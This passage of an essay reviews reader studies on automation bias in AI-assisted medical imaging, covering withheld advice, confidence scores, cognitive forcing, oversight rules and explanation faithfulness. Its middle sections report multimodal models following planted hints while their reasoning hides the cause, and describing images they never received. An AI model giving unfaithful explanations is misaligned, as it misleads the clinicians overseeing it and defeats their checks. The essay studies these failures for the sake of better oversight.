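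Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the disease was absent. Before continuing, they had to tick a box confirming that when the AI deferred, it might have judged the condition either present or absent, but they may have forgotten this while reading. The remaining scores could also mislead them. If a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the software shows a high score for pneumonia but defers on heart failure, the clinician may stop looking after finding pneumonia. Radiologists in the mammography study by Taib and colleagues missed more cancers when the AI left them unmarked, perhaps for a similar reason.

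Experience with such software may help. Among clinicians who had never used it in practice, missed treatments rose by 13 points when the model deferred, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

A real system would also hide some good advice. When the scores were mostly right, showing them raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 86%. Hiding a misleading score therefore gains about 9 points, and hiding a helpful one loses about 6. If w is the share of hidden scores that are misleading, withholding improves diagnosis when

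9w > 6(1 − w)

which is true when w is above 0.4. For treatment decisions, the threshold is about 0.5. If an AI is wrong on 5% of cases and hides 5% of its answers, those hidden answers would have to include at least 40% of all its mistakes. That is a demanding standard for a confidence score, which was only a weak guide to false alarms in the chest X-ray models that Chapagai and colleagues tested.

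A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom used an AI model that estimates both the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty, as HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025) describes. The team proposed letting the model alone decide whether to recall a woman when its uncertainty is low enough, and having two radiologists read the remaining mammograms. They tested this strategy retrospectively on more than 40,000 examinations. It cut the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection rates, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

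In a retrospective test, however, radiologists read the mammograms without knowing which ones the AI was unsure about, so the result depends on the assumption that Jabbour and colleagues found doubtful. Verboom also told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about, so handing them a difficult case doesn't guarantee a correct reading. When the AI is confident but wrong, no radiologist reads the examination to catch the error.

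### Showing how sure the AI is

Instead of hiding doubtful answers, software can show a probability with every answer. The probability is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right:

P(answer is right, given a stated confidence of p) = p

Out of 100 answers with a stated confidence of 80%, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the AI is overconfident, and a reader who believes the number will trust the AI too much.

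Calibrated confidence scores don't help experts catch errors unless they are also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right on 90% of cases and attaches "90%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the reader can't tell from the scores which answers to doubt.

For a yes-or-no question, a good confidence score can help settle a disagreement. Suppose the reader is right with probability r and the AI with probability p, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

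p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

If a reader who is right 70% of the time disagrees with the AI, and their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right is 63% when its stated confidence is 80%, and 39% when it is 60%. The reader should switch to the AI's answer in the first case but not in the second. In practice, the reader's and the AI's errors are related, as Verboom's comment suggests, because some images are hard for both.

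Scores on a screen also may not be probabilities. In their experiment, Jabbour and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 50 was the cut-off for every disease. A score of 60 for COPD meant that the model's output was somewhat above its cut-off, not that the patient had a 60% chance of having COPD.

Clinicians seem to respond to displayed uncertainty, but not always enough. In the breast cancer experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, low confidence scores made the 28 participants agree with the AI less and take longer. High scores lowered accuracy but did not significantly raise agreement, so over-reliance may not explain the drop. In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, before the display showed the AI's certainty, clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnoses at 7.54 out of 10 when the AI was certain and 7.47 when it was not. With the AI's certainty displayed, the ratings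 were 7.82 and 7.69, so the information barely changed the gap.

In a smaller test focused on wrong answers, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts a model's classifications of blood cells with uncertainty scores. The experts still agreed with the model's wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses. When the researchers added an explanation of where the uncertainty came from, it sometimes made the experts more confident in the model on wrong answers with fairly low uncertainty, because the explanation matched their own doubts. The test had no group without uncertainty scores, so the scores may still have prevented some errors.

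Telling people how accurate the AI is overall may not be enough for them to use it well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they scored only 49.8%. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI.

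Manisha Bahl and colleagues reported much larger gains in mammography research presented at the RSNA radiology conference in late 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes software that sorts each mammogram into one of three zones. In two zones, the software treats the AI's positive or negative answer as reliable, and in the third it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this framework, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading.

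The comparison with unassisted reading and Bahl's call for "larger reader studies" suggest that radiologists took part. But Hall doesn't report how many readers or cases there were, or give separate results for cases where the advice was wrong. The test set was also far from ordinary screening. About a third of the women cleared by unassisted reading had cancer (a negative predictive value of 66.4%).

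The framework also did not significantly improve the AUC, which measures how well readings separate cancers from normal cases across all cut-offs. If radiologists had simply become readier to recall women, sensitivity would also have risen without a better AUC. Specificity did not differ significantly, which is evidence against this, but a small study could easily miss a fall. The result is promising for finding cancers, but it doesn't yet show that readers learned when to distrust the AI.

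### Making people think first

Hospitals can also keep the advice the same but change when readers see it. Veterinary radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice followed it less often, and the results of the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues were in the same direction.

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt quick acceptance of advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to replace. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time and gave reasons for its suggested replacements. Some participants saw the suggestions and reasons immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

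| Ingredient chosen correctly | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People followed wrong advice 64% of the time when they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design (p = 0.003). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Some participants who saw the advice immediately also saw the AI's confidence level when it was uncertain, but this made no significant difference.

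Total accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, so people must have done worse on the cases the AI got right. Working back from the table, their accuracy on those cases was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. In terms of q, the share of cases the AI gets right, it raises total accuracy only when

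19(1 − q) > 5q

which is true when q is below about 0.79. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would catch more of its errors but make more mistakes overall, if they behaved as they did here.

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that people also gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so cognitive forcing may be least helpful to the readers who need it most.

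Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested giving people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, in two tasks: finding shortest paths and correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Full explanations are probably easy to verify in both tasks, but an explanation of a scan usually isn't.

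The main problem with having dermatologists answer before they see the AI's advice may be stubbornness. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they kept a correct first answer in 85.6% of cases where the AI was wrong. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 10% of the time. They rejected right advice about as often as wrong advice, so they were resisting the AI in general, not just its errors.

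When clinicians answer first, they can also influence the AI, if it is a language model that reads what they have written. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance, compared with 75% without AI. Those who went first entered their own answers into the system. In a sample of 29 of those cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI can give a more independent second opinion if it answers before it receives the clinician's diagnosis and its answer is shown only after the clinician has answered.

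### Deleting the AI's answer from the record

A radiologist who overrules an AI may worry about how that would look if the AI turned out to be right. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether keeping the AI's result in the patient's file makes disagreement harder. Six radiologists each read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether the patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had realized the cover story was false. They invented the AI's results, which were wrong on 12 X-rays, missing four cancers and raising eight false alarms.

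In one session, the radiologists believed that the file would keep the AI's result, and in another that the hospital would delete it. In the last session, the file kept the result, and a box marked any suspicious area the AI reported.

| What the radiologists saw | Cancers missed when the AI missed them | Unneeded CT scans when the AI raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
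| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy in every condition. Deleting the result significantly reduced unneeded scans (p = 0.03) but not missed cancers (p = 0.13). Boxes significantly reduced missed cancers (p = 0.04) but not unneeded scans (p = 0.19). These significant results look fragile because each percentage comes from only 20 readings for missed cancers and 40 for unneeded scans, so the improvements amount to two or three readings each.

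The effect of the boxes on missed cancers is odd, because the AI drew no box on a cancer it missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for images the AI called normal. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice or growing suspicion could also explain the improvement.

A real risk of being sued might make the record matter more than it did in an experiment with no legal consequences. But a hospital that deletes the AI's answers can't later find out how often they were wrong or whether one contributed to a missed cancer.

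### Time pressure

All of these measures require readers to have enough time to think. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells in each image, with a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true share, because 25% is the minimum needed for a type of DNA test. The AI's advice turned a correct first estimate into a wrong one in 38 of 560 cases (the 7% rate of automation bias) and corrected a wrong first estimate in 29.

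Experts gave in to wrong advice in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. When they gave in, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they had only 19 such estimates in each condition. A rough calculation from the published spreads gives an interval for the effect of time pressure on the average error, from about 4 points smaller to 21 points larger, so the difference could be chance.

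There is better evidence that hurried experts rely on the AI more. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown (p = 0.017). Relying on it wasn't always a mistake, since the countdown raised the average error across all images from 13.6 to 15.3 points without AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. The display also included explanations, in the form of example images and markings of the detected cells, but they did not stop wrong advice from overturning correct estimates.

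The researchers acknowledge that a countdown is a crude imitation of a backlog of cases. Still, a hospital that uses AI to have each radiologist read more scans may get less checking from them than it expects.

### How the measures compare with explanations

Several experiments measured accuracy without AI, with wrong advice, and with wrong advice plus some remedy. This makes it possible to compare how much of the damage each remedy undid:

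| Remedy | Readers | Points lost to wrong advice | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding advice, diagnosis | Hospital clinicians | 10 | 9 |
| Withholding advice, treatment | Hospital clinicians | 12 | 5 |
| Cognitive forcing | Online workers | 41 | 19 |
| Deleting the result, missed cancers | Radiologists | 30 | 6 |
| Deleting the result, false alarms | Radiologists | 35 | 6 |
| Marked region, missed cancers | Radiologists | 30 | 12 |
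| Marked region, false alarms | Radiologists | 35 | 6 |
| Heat map, Michigan | Hospital clinicians | 11 | 2 |
| Heat map, Xu | Members of the public | 15 | −1 |
| Written explanation, Xu | Members of the public | 15 | −7 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods strictly, but withholding and forcing have a better record here than heat maps or written explanations. The main exception is the Milan mammography experiment, where heat maps roughly halved the errors on altered grades, though it had no comparable figures without AI.

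Withholding advice performed best partly because the researchers already knew which advice was wrong. It also keeps the AI's errors from clinicians without making them any better at spotting one they do see. Forcing led people to reject more wrong advice themselves, but the participants were members of the public judging meals, and they also saw the AI's explanations. They still did far worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

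## Overseeing multimodal AI through its explanations

Hospitals can choose whether to withhold doubtful advice or make readers answer first, but regulators increasingly require somebody to oversee the AI. The EU AI Act's current rule on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of possible automation bias.

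Overseers can know about automation bias and still give in to it, and the article sets no minimum for how many wrong answers they must catch. A hospital could warn its radiologists about the bias, show them heat maps and still not know how many errors they miss. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of naming this bias in a law. They find that the law divides responsibility unevenly between providers, which supply the AI and must enable awareness of the bias, and deployers, which use it. Yet deployers such as hospitals control much of what affects over-reliance, including workload and whether clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice.

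These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, which describes the provisional deal of May 2026, lists medical devices among those products.

US rules link oversight to explanations more directly. The law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. The FDA suggests giving clinicians a plain-language account of how the software works, what data it relies on and how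 it performed in clinical studies. It also suggests that the software flag missing or corrupted patient data. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review.

The exemption does not cover software that processes or analyses a medical image. X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology slides and skin photographs all count, so image-reading AI like that tested in the reader studies remains a regulated device, however good its explanations are. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that drafts a summary and a guideline-based diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, as long as a clinician reviews the draft. If the same software also analyses the image, the requirements apply. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, GPT-5 worked from written descriptions and GPT-4o from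 the images themselves, so the exemption could cover a product that works like the first but not one that works like the second.

This line depends on what goes into the software, not on how much of it the model uses.

### Does the model use the image?

A multimodal model's explanation usually describes an image and draws a conclusion from it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that models write such descriptions even without an image. The researchers asked questions about pictures in 20 categories but attached no pictures. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in benchmark testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses based on missing scans and photographs,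 it named diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common answers.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard tests with the images removed, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average. That figure somewhat overstates the models' reliance on text. If a model scores 70% on a test with four options per question, random guessing would score 25%, which is already 36% of the model's accuracy. The wording of some questions also reveals the answer. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) shows examples from two common medical test sets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, in which models give essentially the same response with or without the image, and VQA-RAD was one of the six tests. A model might also rely on the text only when it has no image.

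Swapping the image is a better test, because the model still has an X-ray to read. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems whose parameters anyone can download 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia. They then kept the question but substituted another patient's X-ray, once so that the correct answer stayed the same and once so that it reversed. A system that read every X-ray correctly would keep all its answers in the first case and change all of them in the second.

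Two of the systems received only the question, and one, RAD-DINO, was a conventional image classifier that received only the X-ray. The last two columns cover questions about findings that the system had answered correctly on the original X-ray:

| System | Accuracy | Answers changed when the correct answer stayed the same | Answers changed when the correct answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2% | 17.7% | 59.5% |
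| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral's answers changed almost as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have reversed. The other three multimodal models clearly used the image, but when a new X-ray made their correct answers wrong, they still kept about half of those answers.

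Much of this would not have shown up in accuracy scores alone. MedGemma-27B-text never received an X-ray, yet it scored higher than two of the multimodal models. It scored 91.8% on one group of 452 questions where the finding was always present, because it answered yes to nearly everything. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

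The swap test has its own weakness. Two patients who differ in whether they have pneumonia may also differ in their tubes, their posture and the machine that took the X-ray. A model that responds to any of these would appear to detect the disease. The results also come from fairly small, freely available models, so they don't show how often the leading commercial ones answer without using an X-ray they have received.

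Consistency and confidence can also mislead an overseer about a model's reliability. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested whether medical models give the same answer when someone rewords the question. MedGemma-27B was relatively consistent, but more than 80% of its answers also matched those it gave without the image, so some of its consistency may come from ignoring it. Lotfinia and colleagues took questions that Qwen3-VL had answered correctly and blacked out the region of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. The model had been more confident in the answers that didn't depend on this region: its original confidence averaged 94% for answers that stayed the same and 82% for those that changed.

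### Does the written reasoning show what drove the answer?

An explanation that fits the image does not prove that the model used the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on the questions from a large chest X-ray test, without the images. On new questions from the same test, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, using only patterns in the wording. It also produced explanations comparable to those of multimodal models, and in some cases indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

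Researchers can test whether an explanation reports the real cause of an answer by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 simple pictures of coloured polygons on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small multimodal model, had named the right colour. They added marks to each image that endorsed a wrong answer, leaving the polygon itself unchanged. The model then chose the endorsed colour on 44 of the 50 pictures, and in 40 of those 44 its reasoning did not mention the marks. In one case, it reported that a purple polygon was red, as if it had seen that colour in the image.

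When the researchers added a written hint endorsing the same wrong answer, the model chose that answer on 49 pictures. Only six of those explanations mentioned neither the marks nor the hint. Measured by disclosure alone, the model had greatly improved, although it was making more mistakes. The disclosure was also partial, because 41 of the 49 still left out the marks.

Asking the model to be more open did not reduce its errors. On 40 of the pictures, the researchers told the model to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any hints. It then acknowledged the hint in every wrong answer, but still chose the endorsed answer 39 times, as often as before. With the same request on a set of recoloured photographs, the error rate rose from 83% to 95%.

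Results varied between models. Qwen3.5-9B followed the misleading marks on only 8 of its 48 pictures, and on 24 when the hint was added. None of the pictures were medical, but hospitals have similar cues. A referral that reads "pneumonia?" is rather like the written hint, and an arrow left by an earlier reader is like the marks. If a model's answer comes from the referral, its explanation may still describe only the lungs.

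### Three conditions for catching an error

Oversight by explanation works reliably only if the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, looks different when the answer is wrong, and can be checked against the image by the overseer. An invented case shows how each condition can fail while the other two hold. A patient has a cough, and the referral mentions possible pneumonia. The patient doesn't have pneumonia, but the model says they do.

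| Condition that fails | What drove the answer | What the account describes | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The word "pneumonia" in the referral | A dense white patch in the right lung | Sees that there is no patch and rejects the answer |
| Visible difference | A faint shadow from an old scar | A faint shadow in the right lung | Finds the shadow and accepts the answer |
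| Ability to check | Blood vessels that resemble air bronchograms | Air bronchograms, which are air-filled airways visible against diseased lung | Doesn't know what these look like and accepts the answer |

In the referral case, the overseer catches the error even though the model's explanation is false, because they can easily check the X-ray for the invented patch. But the explanation misleads them about the cause of the error. They may conclude that the model is bad at judging white patches and miss the remedy, which is to hide the referral from it. If the next patient has a harmless patch in that lung, the same mistake will come with a description that fits the X-ray.

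An overseer can't tell whether a model's explanation is faithful just by reading it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this point about answers that ignore an image the model has received, which can't be identified from the output alone. The researchers therefore compare the model's responses with and without the image, but even this comparison gives only an indirect sign.

The scar case is the most troubling because a faithful explanation and a careful radiologist still lead to the wrong diagnosis. The explanation is true, but it would be equally true of a patient with pneumonia. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found this kind of failure in multimodal models, whose reasoning sometimes described the image correctly but still led to a wrong answer. Clinically correct descriptions misled readers in the same way in the experiments by Kayser and by Song. A more faithful explanation would not help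 the overseer, who needs evidence that distinguishes a scar from an infection, such as an earlier X-ray showing the same shadow.

An overseer's ability to check for air bronchograms depends on their training as much as on the model. If the model wrongly cites them, a chest radiologist could reject the explanation in seconds, but the technical term may make the answer more convincing to someone without that training.

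### Linking statements to places in the image

Developers can make a model's explanation easier to check by tying each statement to a location on the image. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected data for training a model to do this. They asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to interpret chest X-rays aloud while using a cursor to trace the areas they were considering. This produced 103,592 spoken interpretations of 50,312 X-rays, with each finding linked to points on the image.

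Existing models were weak at stating where findings were. Three radiologists rated written reasoning from GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5 alongside the human participants' interpretations, without knowing the source of each. The humans averaged 4.88 out of 5 for locating findings correctly, compared with 4.34 for MedGemma, 3.79 for GPT 5.2 and 3.50 for Claude. GPT 5.2 and Claude scored lowest on X-rays that showed disease, at 3.42 and 2.96, compared with more than 4 on normal X-rays.

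Sharma and colleagues then trained one model, CheXthought-VLM, on the spoken reasoning and the locations, and another on the reasoning alone. They blacked out the part of each X-ray that showed the disease and counted how often a model still reported it. MedGemma did so in 47.4% of cases, the model trained on reasoning alone in 6%, and CheXthought-VLM in 4%. The radiologists' reasoning therefore seems to have helped a great deal, while the locations added no detectable benefit on this test (p = 0.46). CheXthought-VLM did diagnose more accurately on X-rays from two other collections, getting 62.7% right compared with 52.3% for the model trained without locations.

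A model can also score low on the blackout test because it misses disease in the first place. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the researchers' starting model, kept reporting the hidden disease in 19.6% of cases, a much lower rate than MedGemma's. But it correctly identified the disease in only 4.3% of abnormal X-rays in the other collections, so it had few findings to withdraw.

Despite this training, every model, including CheXthought-VLM, reported disease every time the researchers asked for an interpretation without supplying an image. After training on locations, the average correlation between the model's heat maps and the areas radiologists had traced fell from 0.083 to about zero. Heat maps are doubtful evidence of what a multimodal model relied on, but this result suggests that a model's statement can point to the right place without the model having relied on that part of the image.

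Some findings have no single correct location. Lotfinia and colleagues asked two radiologists to rate 120 boxes that other radiologists had drawn around findings. One judged that only 58 covered the main location, and the other only 47. They accepted every box around an enlarged heart but almost none around oedema, which spreads fluid through both lungs. Blacking out the marked region changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of another's, so experts can often reach the diagnosis from the rest of the image. A box accompanying a diagnosis of oedema may therefore give an overseer very little to check.

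Sharma and colleagues did not test whether the linked statements help people find errors. The nearest evidence isn't encouraging, since neither Chanda's outlined features nor Kayser's pairing of text with heat maps clearly helped readers catch more errors than the answer alone. Neither display came from a model trained to link each sentence to a region, so a reader study of CheXthought-VLM would be worth running. It would need one comparison group that sees only the answers and another that sees the reasoning without the locations.

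### Overseers who are not radiologists

People also use multimodal models to read photographs, documents and video, and most people who check the output are less trained for the task than radiologists are for reading scans. The closest match among the reader studies is probably Xu's experiment, in which members of the public followed the AI more when they saw written explanations, whether it was right or wrong. I expect the same result wherever the person checking the output finds the image hard to judge.

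However, many everyday images are easy to judge. Anyone with normal colour vision can see that a polygon is purple, so they would quickly notice the error that Qwen2.5-VL confidently explained. In such tasks, the overseer can check the answer directly and hardly needs the explanation.

That works only if the overseer looks at the image. Participants in the reader studies always had it in front of them, but someone supervising thousands of automated decisions may read only the text. Asadi and colleagues found that models describe missing images in great detail, down to the number on a car's licence plate. Someone who reads only the model's account therefore cannot tell when a photograph has failed to upload. A simple program that checks whether the file arrived would catch this failure better than a human overseer.

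Errors may also be much rarer than in the experiments, which would make a smaller share of objections correct. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of 1,000 images, and overseers behave like Kayser's readers did with advice alone. They would reject about five of the 10 wrong answers and about 259 of the 990 right ones, so only 2% of their objections would be correct. Overseers who are later told whether their objections were correct would soon learn to stop objecting, and would then miss the five errors they had been catching.

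The AI Act relies on repeated human checks instead of explanations for one sensitive image task, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before an organisation acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum uses if they consider it disproportionate. The rule doesn't say how the two people must check the match, and the second check would add little if both merely read the same persuasive explanation.

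### Explanations as audit tools

Researchers found the bias in the network that distinguished doctors from nurses by looking for a pattern across many heat maps. Developers of multimodal models can look for patterns across written explanations in the same way, and they can also change the input and run the model again.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 50 wrong. Its explanations mention the patient's history in 15 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones. A clinician who sees such an explanation has little reason to reject the answer, because the model is right in 95 of those 110 cases, but a developer looking at all the results can see that mentions of history are three times as common among the errors (30% against 10%), a difference very unlikely to be chance. The developer can then delete the history from the model's input, run the same X-rays again and count how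 many answers change.

This works even if the explanations are unfaithful, because the developer uses them to form a suspicion and then tests it by changing the input. If the answers stay the same without the history, the developer learns that the explanations were misleading.

An audit shouldn't depend on explanations alone, since they may omit what drives a model's answers. The swap test by Lotfinia and colleagues needs only X-rays with known findings, not explanations, and it showed that LLaVA-Med always answered yes. Auditors can also plant misleading hints to test whether a model follows them. Rahimiakbar and colleagues recommend recording whether the model followed the hint and whether its explanation mentioned it in the same cases. A developer who tracked only the mentions would have thought that Qwen2.5-VL was improving.

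A second model used to check the first one's explanations may share its mistakes. Sharma and colleagues compared GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5 on the same X-rays. On pneumothorax, or air around the lung, the models disagreed with one another 20.9% of the time and with human readings 34.0% of the time. Agreement between the models would have made some of their answers look safer than they were.

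An audit finds patterns across many patients, so unlike a good overseer, it can't catch a one-off mistake, and a hospital with different scanners or patients may need to repeat it. But its results can show overseers where to be careful. When Lotfinia and colleagues swapped the X-ray for one that reversed the correct answer, the four systems that used the image changed between 67% and 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). For collapsed lung tissue, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. A hospital that knew this could tell its radiologists to ignore what those three systems write about collapsed tissue, even when it sounds convincing.
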